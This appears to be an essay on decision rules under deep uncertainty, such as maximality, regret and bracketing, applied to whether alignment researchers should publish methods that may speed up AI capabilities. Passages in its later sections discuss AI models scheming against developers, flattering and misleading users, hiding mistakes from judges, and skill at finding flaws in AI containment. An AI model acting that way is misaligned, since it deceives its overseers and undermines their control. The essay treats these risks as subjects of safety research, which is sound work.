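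- Abstaining is worth 20p, which is at least 6.

The worst-case rule now favors publishing, and the best-case rule switches from publishing to abstaining. The other rules in the table give the same results as before. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) identify the underlying fault: the worst-case rule violates Independence, roughly the principle that combining each of two options with the same third gamble should not reverse a preference between them. They add that such rules lead to inconsistent choices in some sequences of decisions.

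The best-case rule ranks options by their highest possible expected value, so it treats the most favourable probability as correct. It recommends publishing, but would do so even if p could be as high as 1.

The midpoint rule and the equal-weight rule are meant to avoid both extremes. They always agree in a problem like this because each option's expected value is linear in p. Elga objects that midpoints bring back the precision the range was supposed to avoid, and the same objection applies to exact weights. In this example, though, the exact weight hardly matters. If w is the weight on the worst value, publishing scores 4 − 8w and limited sharing scores 2.2 − 2.4w, so limited sharing ranks first for any w between about 0.32 and 0.92.

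Regret is the difference between an option's expected value and that of the best option at the same p. If p is 0.3, abstaining gives up the 4 units that publishing would have brought, and if p is 0.7, publishing loses 4 units that abstaining would have saved. The regret from limited sharing never exceeds 1.8, so a rule that minimises the largest regret selects it. The rule assumes that we should care about how far we fall short of what we could have achieved.

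The standard objection is that adding an option nobody chooses can change which option the rule selects. Suppose the researcher could also campaign for companies to abandon the method, and the campaign is worth −10 if spillovers don't dominate and +10 if they do. The campaign would be worth 4 when p is 0.7, so the maximum regret of limited sharing rises to 4.2. The maximum regret of abstaining stays at 4, and publishing and campaigning each have a maximum regret of 8. The rule now selects abstaining, even though the only change is the addition of a campaign she won't run.

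### Money pumps

Maximality and E-admissibility leave the researcher with incomplete preferences, since publishing and abstaining are incomparable for her. Some philosophers argue that such preferences are irrational because they expose people to money pumps, which are series of choices that each seem acceptable but together leave someone worse off than they could have been.

Suppose the researcher can publish today or wait a month. If she waits, she can then abstain or publish late. Publishing late is worth 9.5 − 20p, and she can't compare that with abstaining, so she may publish late, even though publishing today would have been worth 0.5 units more whatever p is.

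*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) calls this pattern the single-souring money pump. Gustafsson thinks a rational person would avoid it by publishing today, since waiting can't lead to anything she prefers and might lead to something worse. But he then describes a longer pump that exploits this precaution. Suppose the researcher receives the following offers in order and can refuse any of the first three:

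1. Publish at a cost of 0.5.
2. Publish at a cost of 1.
3. Abstain at no cost.
4. Either publish at no cost or abstain at a cost of 0.5.

She works backwards from the last offer, where she might choose either option. If she refused offer 3, she might end up paying to abstain, and she couldn't get anything she prefers to abstaining for free, so as a precaution she would accept it. Refusing offer 2 would then lead to abstaining for free, which she can't compare with publishing at a cost of 1, so she might accept offer 2. If she refused offer 1, she might therefore end up paying 1 to publish, and she couldn't get anything she prefers to publishing at a cost of 0.5. She accepts offer 1 and pays 0.5, although she could have published for free by refusing the first three offers.

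Like Elga, Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open should affect a choice. Many replies reject this assumption. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) favour wise choice, an approach by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz that compares whole plans. "Wait, then publish late" is worse than "publish today" at every p, so the researcher rules it out from the start. "Wait, then abstain" remains permissible, but if she waits, she must then abstain.

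*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by Petersen, also defends choosing between plans, and applies the idea to AI agents. A commenter objects that an agent that has settled on a plan behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that the agent might choose a different plan if it faced the same options again, so it still has no preference between the plans.

A simpler policy is to give up an option only for one that is strictly better. Thornley points out in a comment on *Why Not Subagents* that this prevents the simple pump but can miss improvements. Suppose the researcher is about to publish a paper but could withdraw it and later publish a better version. She doesn't prefer withdrawing to publishing, so under this policy she wouldn't withdraw the paper and would never publish the better version.

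Comparing whole plans seems to work well for one person, who can easily remember why she decided to wait. It helps a research field less, because one group may delay a method expecting that nobody will release it, and another group with no part in that plan may then publish it late.

Schervish and colleagues prove that maximality, E-admissibility and the worst-case rule all pass a weaker test, which is that they never require someone to accept a set of bets that adds up to a certain loss when the alternative to each bet is not betting. Money pumps and Elga's two bets show only that a rule may permit, without requiring, choices that miss a certain gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

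### Bracketing

All the rules so far compare total consequences. Kollin and colleagues, including DiGiovanni, propose bracketing, which means setting aside the beneficiaries we are clueless about and deciding by the effects on the rest.

They illustrate it with Mogensen's two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation gives 10 units of value to one child, and Make-A-Wish gives 1 unit to another. Future generations gain 50 units, or lose 100 if the world runs out of resources. The probability of running out is 0.3 if the money goes to Make-A-Wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if it goes to the foundation, since saving lives might increase the population. The total expected value is 6 for Make-A-Wish and between −60 and +15 for the foundation, so we can't compare them. If we set future generations aside, the foundation is better because it gives 10 units rather than 1.

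Bracketing has two forms. In bottom-up bracketing, we set aside each beneficiary for whom it is unclear which option is better, then add up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, we find the largest groups whose combined welfare we can compare across the options. We then rank one option above another if the first is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

An example from Kollin and colleagues, with names added, shows how the results can differ. Nobody knows anything about the probability of the event.

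| | Ann | Bo | Cy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

We can't tell which option is better for Bo or for Cy. Under bottom-up bracketing, we therefore set both aside and pick A because it gives Ann one unit. But B produces 9 more units in total whatever happens. Under top-down bracketing, we pick B because we can compare the total for all three people, and Kollin and colleagues prefer this form for that reason. Impartial Partially's *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026) defends the bottom-up form by arguing that altruists should care about separate people. This is appealing, but an altruist who wants to help everyone will find it hard to accept a certain loss of 9 units.

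Either form can also fail to give an answer. Suppose publishing certainly helps people who use AI assistants and certainly harms people who lose work to the assistants, but nobody knows which effect is larger. There is no single beneficiary to set aside, and the two groups favour different options.

### Rankings that go in a circle

Both forms of bracketing can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kollin and colleagues give a case with two beneficiaries, again with an event of unknown probability:

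| Option | Ann | Bo, if the event happens | Bo, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Bo might do better with either A or B, so only Ann's interests count, and A ranks above B. B ranks above C for the same reason. But Bo is sure to get 8 or 10 units more from C than from A, which outweighs Ann's loss of 2, so C ranks above A. The ranking is circular because Bo's interests count in only one of the three comparisons.

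Some philosophers think "better than" by definition can't go in a circle. Kollin and colleagues answer that bracketing can rank options by whether we should choose them, even if that isn't the same as ranking them by which is better. For a single choice among A, B and C, they suggest excluding an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats, which permits all three.

Circular preferences can also be turned into a money pump. To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues first use wise choice to remove plans that do badly by total expected value, then apply bracketing to the remaining plans. They are not confident that this is the best version, because it may fail to recommend gathering information that would change which beneficiaries count. This could be a serious weakness when the rule is applied to alignment research, because a researcher who sets aside everyone affected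 by spillovers might never study spillovers, and so never learn enough to take those people into account.

### A safety project with near-term benefits

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours near-term causes, since we are usually less clueless about the near future than about the distant future. Greaves and MacAskill don't think uncertainty undermines the case for long-term work. They doubt that a reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which spending $100 to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified, because such efforts can backfire in ways nobody has thought of. If Greaves and MacAskill are right, we aren't clueless about future people, and bracketing gives no reason to set them aside. Whether bracketing favours near-term causes therefore depends on how wide a range of probabilities is reasonable.

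Suppose the ranges are wide, and publishing the instruction-following method has these effects compared with abstaining:

- It prevents accidents this year, which is worth 2 units to the people who use AI assistants.
- It changes the prospects of people living when very capable AI arrives by anything from −50 to +30 units.
- It changes the prospects of later generations by anything from −1,000 to +1,000 units.

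If the extremes can occur together, the total ranges from −1,048 to +1,032, so maximality permits either publishing or abstaining. Bracketing sets aside the last two groups and recommends publishing because of the 2-unit benefit. It gives no weight to speculative harms from spillovers or speculative benefits from preventing a catastrophe. If the researcher could instead spend the same effort preventing malaria, with a benefit of 10 units this year, bracketing would recommend that, as long as the effects on everyone else remained equally unclear. It may therefore favour releasing a method she has already developed, but not spending her career developing more.

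This result treats this year's users and the people living when very capable AI arrives as separate beneficiaries, but many of them could be the same people. If such AI is five years away, the method could spare someone an accident now and also affect whether that person survives the decade. If each whole life counts as one beneficiary, it is unclear whether publishing is good for that person overall, so bracketing sets aside all effects on that person, including the avoided accident.

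Kollin and colleagues suggest using short episodes of people's lives, or regions of space and time, as the units. In *Bracketing cluelessness*, Clifton (2025) counts the choice of units among the theory's main challenges. Regions also help with people whose existence depends on whether the research is published. Publishing would cause some happy people to exist and prevent others from existing, so top-down bracketing could produce one group that counts in favour of publishing and another that counts in favour of abstaining. If the units are regions, an unknown future person in a given place counts much the same whoever they turn out to be. But it is hard to see why a region should matter morally, except for the people in it.

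### Bracketing moral views

DiGiovanni extends the idea from beneficiaries to whole moral views in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). Suppose the researcher gives 90% of the weight to impartial concern for total consequences, under which publishing is worth anywhere from −10 to +10. She gives the other 10% to keeping promises, under which publishing is worth −5 because she promised her colleagues not to publish. The weighted average runs from −9.5 to +8.5, so the impartial view's wide range leaves the decision unsettled despite the promise. If she sets aside the impartial view because it gives no clear answer, she should keep her promise.

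This explains how someone who is clueless about total consequences can still think it wrong to kick a puppy. As with beneficiaries, the result can depend on how we divide up the views, such as whether we count loyalty and honesty as one view or two.

### When the rule matters

To go from abstaining to publishing, a researcher with a single probability would have to lower it from above 0.67 to below 0.43. One with a range of probabilities can make the same change without new evidence by switching from the worst-case rule to the best-case rule. Few people would defend the best-case rule, but even switching from the worst-case rule to the midpoint rule moves her from abstaining to limited sharing. Two people who disagree about publishing a safety method may therefore agree about spillovers and disagree only about how to handle uncertainty.

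Better evidence can make this disagreement irrelevant. If the researcher could narrow her range for p from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.65, all seven rules in the table would select limited sharing. She might be able to do this for a question such as how quickly companies would adopt her method. Nobody has shown how to do it for the value of the whole future, and for that question the choice of rule can matter as much as the evidence.

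## Working rules for researchers and funders

Formal rules for choosing under uncertainty start from the expected value of each option, which hardly anyone choosing an alignment project has estimated. Researchers and funders mostly rely on rougher rules based on something easier to judge, such as whether a company would do the work anyway.

### Avoiding every spillover

The strictest rule is to do no work that could advance capabilities. Someone who follows it needs to know only whether a project could advance them, not by how much. But *Anti-Slop Interventions?* points out that most research in the field affects both safety and capabilities in practice. Taken literally, the rule would end most work on training methods, much of interpretability and many evaluations, whatever their benefits.

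*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which the AI company Conjecture published in February 2023, compares speeding up AI to stealing, which may sometimes be necessary but needs a much stronger justification than most actions. One reason it gives is that capabilities work brings money and prestige, so people will find arguments for it faster than arguments against it. In the comments, a researcher who has worked on alignment at Google DeepMind replies that many alignment researchers feel quite different pressures. They dislike the thought of contributing to a disaster, and their friends admire them for working on safety. If that is right, requiring a stronger justification could add to an existing bias towards caution. Nobody has measured either bias, and both probably vary with who pays the researcher.

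A narrower rule forbids only work whose direct purpose is to advance capabilities. It is much easier to follow, because people usually know what they are trying to do. But it permits any work that advances capabilities as a side effect, and it would have permitted the early work on training models with human feedback.

Avoiding research that advances capabilities could also rule out the remedy for a serious danger. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* considers it plausible that catastrophe is most likely to come from "slop", AI work that looks good but is wrong, rather than from an AI that schemes against its developers. Companies that rely on AI systems for safety research might act on a bad solution to the alignment problem without noticing its flaws. Preventing this would require AI systems that reason better, which capabilities researchers also want.

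### Requiring differential progress

Differential progress means advancing safety more than the capabilities that create the danger. Bostrom proposed the general idea for all dangerous technologies, giving vaccines and antiviral drugs as examples from biotechnology. *Safety and General Capabilities* recommends it to AI researchers. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's hypothetical example, researchers should aim for model B, which is safer but no more capable, rather than model C, which is both safer and more capable.

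The rule is harder to apply to a project that resembles model C. Suppose a project advances safety research by two months and capabilities by one. It seems to pass. But in the forum commenter's estimate for the whole field, a month of faster capabilities did ten times as much harm as a month of safety research did good. At that rate the project does five times as much harm as good. The proper condition is:

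safety gained > C × capabilities gained

where C is the relative harm of a month's acceleration. People who agree about everything a project will achieve can still disagree about whether it passes, because they disagree about C.

Soares distrusts the rule because he considers alignment research largely serial. A project may finish much of the work that people can do in parallel, and so look well worth doing, yet by advancing capabilities leave less time for the steps that must be done in sequence. He thinks most research defended as differential progress does more harm than good.

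A commenter on Soares's *a note about differential technological development* says that most of the ways a project could help alignment haven't happened yet. A researcher can therefore reach whichever conclusion she prefers about the project, and she will probably prefer the one that lets her continue it.

Researchers can limit this freedom by testing a model's general abilities before and after the safety work, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. These tests can detect improvements in the model, but they miss other effects of the method, such as attracting investment or making an early release possible.

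Governments could apply the same idea to whole classes of capabilities. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes that an international project should speed up helpful capabilities relative to dangerous ones, such as those of a superintelligent agent with wide powers in the real world. Someone would have to decide which capabilities are helpful, and in 2026 AI safety researchers disagreed sharply about whether one of them was.

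### The debate about conceptual reasoning

Conceptual reasoning is reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check, so people make progress on them mainly by argument. Much of philosophy and parts of alignment research are like this. Caspar Oesterheld works on improving conceptual reasoning in AI models at Redwood Research, often with Anthropic, according to his profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

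In August 2026, researchers from Redwood and Anthropic described on Anthropic's alignment blog how they measure AI models' reasoning about conceptual questions. One dataset has close to 14,000 consistency checks written by AI models, but only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved count towards the overall score. They think a model that contradicts itself on such questions probably reasons about them badly. Another dataset has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, including some about an AI that deals with near copies of itself.

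Supporters of this work expect companies to hand over much of their safety research to AI systems. Ordinary training improves programming and similar skills faster than conceptual reasoning, because a computer can check the results. Supporters want models to become good at conceptual reasoning early, while they are still too weak to deceive their developers.

The LessWrong post that warned against such projects argues that safety research and AI development share the same bottlenecks. Both require messy reasoning and work on tasks without a known right answer, and today's models are poor at both. A narrow improvement may also lead to broader ones. "Let's think step by step" began as a prompt that drew out better answers and later inspired new ways of training models. Any acceleration of AI development would hurt work that better AI can't speed up much, such as getting a bill through Congress.

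The post also accuses some supporters of holding three beliefs that don't fit together:

- Outsiders can easily make models better at conceptual reasoning.
- Conceptual reasoning overlaps with the skills that AI development needs.
- Companies have already made all the easy improvements in AI development.

If the first two are true, outsiders can easily improve a skill that companies need, which seems to contradict the third.

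A researcher who builds datasets of this kind replies with the example of Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One speaker could make a model much better at Ainu, including at debating ethics in it. The model's English debates would hardly improve, even though debating ethics in Ainu overlaps heavily with debating ethics in English. So the three beliefs are consistent, as long as the easy gains are in the part that doesn't overlap.

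I think this answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves the factual question open. A model can learn Ainu using reasoning skills it already has, but learning to judge an argument nobody can check may give it a more general skill, one that would also help it choose between research ideas. Another commenter doubts this would matter much, arguing that a model as good as a human philosopher would be unlikely to invent a better architecture and that progress depends largely on narrow engineering skills.

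The researcher reports that people who work on capabilities usually tell them a philosophy dataset is too different from commercial tasks to improve performance on those tasks. In those people's experience, training on one type of task doesn't transfer very far at smaller scales. But the researcher knows of exceptions, including prompts for longer reasoning and, probably, training models to follow instructions. A new technique is also easier to reuse than new data. For example, someone training a model to design chips would get little help from recordings of philosophers' discussions, but might find a better way to train on questions whose answers can't be checked very useful.

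The critic says they would change their mind if they saw examples of someone improving a narrow skill without discovering a method that works elsewhere. Researchers could look for such examples by training a model on conceptual reasoning and then testing it on AI development tasks. This would directly test differential progress, at least for the effect on the model itself.

A model could also become more dangerous without speeding up AI development. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming. A model that doesn't think clearly about its own goals may never notice that they conflict with its developers' goals. The supporters had called scheming a much more important risk than faster progress, but they expected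 conceptual reasoning to help safety research more than it helped scheming, while williawa expects the opposite.

Who is right depends partly on how companies respond. A company could use the improvement to stop at a smaller model, which would reason well enough to do safety research but be worse at hiding its intentions. If the company instead trained the largest model it could by a fixed date, better conceptual reasoning would only add to the model's ability to scheme. The original critic also doubts that companies will easily trust an AI's research, even if the AI reasons well, because models still flatter and mislead users. The dataset builder answers that current models are aligned enough to be useful, and that Claude Opus 5.5 helps far more with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 did.

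To apply differential progress here, researchers and funders would have to compare the gains in safety research with both the speedup in AI development and the increase in models' ability to scheme. The existing datasets measure how well models reason, but they don't measure any of these three effects.

### Preferring work that companies would not do

The dataset builder worries little about spillovers into general ability because companies already push so hard on it. Funders use similar reasoning when they favour neglected topics. A formula shows what they have to know:

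net effect = (1 − r₁) × b − (1 − r₂) × h

Here b is the safety benefit and h is the harm from spillovers. Without the project, companies would soon have produced the benefit with probability r₁ and made the same advance in capabilities with probability r₂. Suppose b is 1, h is 5 and r₁ is 20%. If r₂ is 95%, the net effect is 0.8 − 0.25, or +0.55. If r₂ is 80%, it is 0.8 − 1, or −0.2. Someone who hasn't seen companies' internal research can't easily tell whether r₂ is 95% or 80%.

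*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* warns that people tend to set r₂ too high. Few researchers work at the leading edge of AI, and an idea that seems obvious to one may not have occurred to the others. The post adds that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution as redundant, the contributions would quickly add up. Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, likewise writes that safety researchers often assume capabilities experts have already thought of anything they might say in public. But some questions are so complex, and connect to so many other subjects, that there are always more lines of thought to pursue. Cameron D. doesn't know what anyone should do about this, and says the answer may be nothing.

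If others would have done the same work anyway, and this shrinks a project's benefit and harm in the same proportion, it can't change which is larger, just as the inevitability of human feedback training can't. Choosing neglected work then makes a project's effect bigger, whether the effect is good or bad. For example, skill at finding flaws in the arrangements meant to contain an AI is neglected, but most safety researchers would be very reluctant to teach it to a model. The rule of choosing neglected work therefore works best after someone has established by other means that the work is beneficial.

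It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether research is neglected. Oesterheld's collaboration with Anthropic shows that a leading company is already interested in conceptual reasoning, but not whether the company would have funded the same work if safety researchers hadn't proposed it.

### Limited publication and the unilateralist's curse

A researcher who has a risky result can still choose who sees it. But if several groups have the same result, any of them can publish it, so the decision falls to the most optimistic group. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, can lead to a harmful release even when every group means well and most judge correctly.

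Suppose five groups independently discover a method, and each makes its own estimate of the method's net effect. The errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a group favours release if its estimate is above zero. The table gives the chance of release for a method that does 1 unit of harm and for one that does 1 unit of good.

| Who decides | Harmful method released | Good method released |
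|---|---|---|
| One group, if only one has the method | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of the five | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | Nearly 0% | 42% |

When any group can publish alone, a harmful method is more likely than not to be published. Giving every group a veto lets the most pessimistic one block a good method. A majority vote does well with both harmful and good methods, so a researcher who cannot organise a vote can at least ask what the other groups think and give their views real weight.

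The calculation assumes independent errors. If the five groups read the same forums and share the same friends, they may make the same mistakes, and a vote helps much less. To vote, the groups also have to know about one another, and telling another group about a method is a form of release. Critics of conceptual reasoning work say that even vague details of a technique can be enough for someone to reproduce it.

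Researchers who work on improving conceptual reasoning have tried limited sharing. In *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and a colleague offered an early dataset, on request, to people who would use it for AI safety or related research. This limits who gets the data but still lets other safety projects use it. They have to judge how each applicant will use the data and whether it will leak. But Anthropic, a collaborator on much of this work, builds some of the most capable models, so the restriction affects small outside groups more than a company that could make great use of the data. As with interpretability research, secrecy also means fewer people can find mistakes.

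The unilateralist's curse also applies to funders. If four of them turn down a project because they think it harmful, a fifth may fund it without knowing why the others refused, even though asking them would take little effort.

### Mixing projects whose risks offset each other

A funder can support several projects at once, and uncertainty about one may cancel uncertainty about another. Suppose an alignment method brings 5 units of safety benefit but makes dangerous AI arrive two months sooner, while a campaign to slow AI down would delay it by two months, offsetting the speedup. People disagree about the value of a month of delay, which could be as high as 4 units, or as low as −1 if the overhang argument is right and delay makes later progress more abrupt.

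| Funded | A month is worth −1 | A month is worth 1 | A month is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method only | +7 | +3 | −3 |
| Campaign only | −2 | +2 | +8 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | +5 |

Either project could do harm by itself, but together they are worth 5 units no matter how much a month is worth. The funder no longer has to settle the value of a month, which is what people disagree about most.

The funder instead has to know how many months each project gains or loses, which is hardly easier. If the campaign fails completely, the result is the same as funding the method alone, a loss of 3 units if a month is worth 4. Political campaigns often fail, while a published method keeps working. The offset also has to reduce the same danger that the method increases. Two extra months before superintelligence arrives don't compensate for a method that helps a small group seize power.

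In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged private statements and revised them in response to each other, and their positions moved much closer together. A funder who would otherwise back only alignment or only slowing AI down could try the same exercise before deciding, since it needs no numbers and may reveal which assumption the choice depends on.

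### Simple heuristics

Rules of thumb, or heuristics, deliberately leave out most of the information in a full estimate. Two examples are "help people see what AI systems are doing" and "don't do anything that you think will directly cause a catastrophe". The philosophers Thorstad and Mogensen discussed heuristics for clueless people in 2020. One argument for heuristics is that a complicated model fitted to very little evidence often captures chance patterns that won't last. Another, which Christiano has made, is that every step in an argument adds another chance to be wrong, so the simplest arguments deserve the most trust.

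DiGiovanni accepts that an effect which depends on a long chain of reasoning is less likely than a direct one, but he objects that indirect effects are so numerous that together they may still matter more. Suppose an action could have three direct effects, each with a probability of one half, and each effect could lead to three more with the same probability. The expected number of effects is then 1.5 at the first step, 2.25 at the second and about 3.4 at the third. Ignoring everything after the first step is reasonable only if the later effects are much smaller or largely cancel out, and he thinks we have no good reason to expect either. He also considers a heuristic's past success weak evidence about the far future, where quite different forces may be at work.

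This objection is strongest when every effect until the end of time counts. A researcher who wants to prevent a catastrophe in the next ten years faces shorter chains of effects, so the direct ones are more likely to dominate. But her heuristics can still conflict. If she builds a good interpretability tool, following "help people see what AI systems are doing" means publishing it, while following "don't speed up AI" may mean keeping it private. To choose, she needs a rough idea of how large each effect is, which the heuristics were supposed to make unnecessary.

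### Building knowledge and resources for later

Someone who can't tell which projects help today might instead try to ensure that wiser or richer people can decide later. DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways of doing this. One is to change the world substantially, for instance by building a movement or gaining influence over AI companies. The other is to change it as little as possible, by saving money, getting to know a few people with similar aims, and doing research but sharing it selectively.

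He thinks the first way has the same problem as any other attempt to steer the future. Building a movement around AI risk might encourage people to develop AI, as the early warnings may have done. Helping the United States win a race to advanced AI might spread liberal democratic values, but it might also raise the risk of misaligned AI enough to outweigh that benefit.

His objections to the second way are subtler. He agrees that our successors might find better projects if they had more money and knowledge. But other people might copy the saver and leave an urgent, valuable project without funds. Someone who spends her evenings looking for a reliable way to do good may notice only certain options and choose a worse one than she otherwise would have. He admits that such worries can seem like nitpicking, but replies that this is only because we give special weight to the effects we intend.

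This reply has some force when applied to total consequences, because one can always ask which effects outweigh the others. It is less persuasive about catastrophe. A funder who pays for a careful measurement of spillovers, and shares the results with a few people first, takes a small risk in return for information that could change many later grants. The main danger of waiting is that very capable AI may arrive before anyone uses the savings, in which case they will have done nothing to make it safer. Anyone following the rule therefore needs a view about how much time is left.

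### One training project under all the rules

Suppose the researcher's instruction-following method, which resembles human feedback training, has two parts. The first is a recipe that gets the same results from half as many human comparisons. The second is a test that shows whether the trained model has hidden a mistake from the people who judge it. She has time to finish only one.

| Rule | Cheaper recipe | Test for hidden mistakes |
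|---|---|---|
| Avoid every spillover | Reject | Reject if developers could train on it |
| Differential progress | Probably fails, since it serves any purpose | Passes if the safety gain is large enough |
| Prefer what companies would not do | Leave it, since it saves them money | Favour it, since customers rarely see the fault |
| Limited publication | Consult other groups before release | Publish results but keep the test questions private |
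| Offsetting projects | Fund only with something that buys time | Needs a smaller offset |
| "Help people see what AI systems are doing" | No guidance | Favour it |
| Build knowledge for later | Adds little | Shows what the training did |

None of the rules favours the recipe over the test, and most favour the test. They agree because the recipe mainly makes training cheaper, while the test reveals something that developers don't know and that customers won't pay them to find out. She should therefore finish the test first. She should also measure the model's general abilities before and after training, because several of the rules rely on estimates of spillover that depend on the result. Instruction-following training is one case where even the dataset builder expects skills to transfer well, so she shouldn't assume that the spillover is small.

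The rules differ on whether she should work on the method. Someone who avoids every spillover would tell her to drop both the test and the recipe if developers could train on the test. A funder with an offsetting project might pay for both. Whether differential progress permits the test depends on C, which she may be no better at estimating than anyone else. She can be fairly sure that the test is a better use of her year than the recipe and still not know whether finishing it is better than doing neither.
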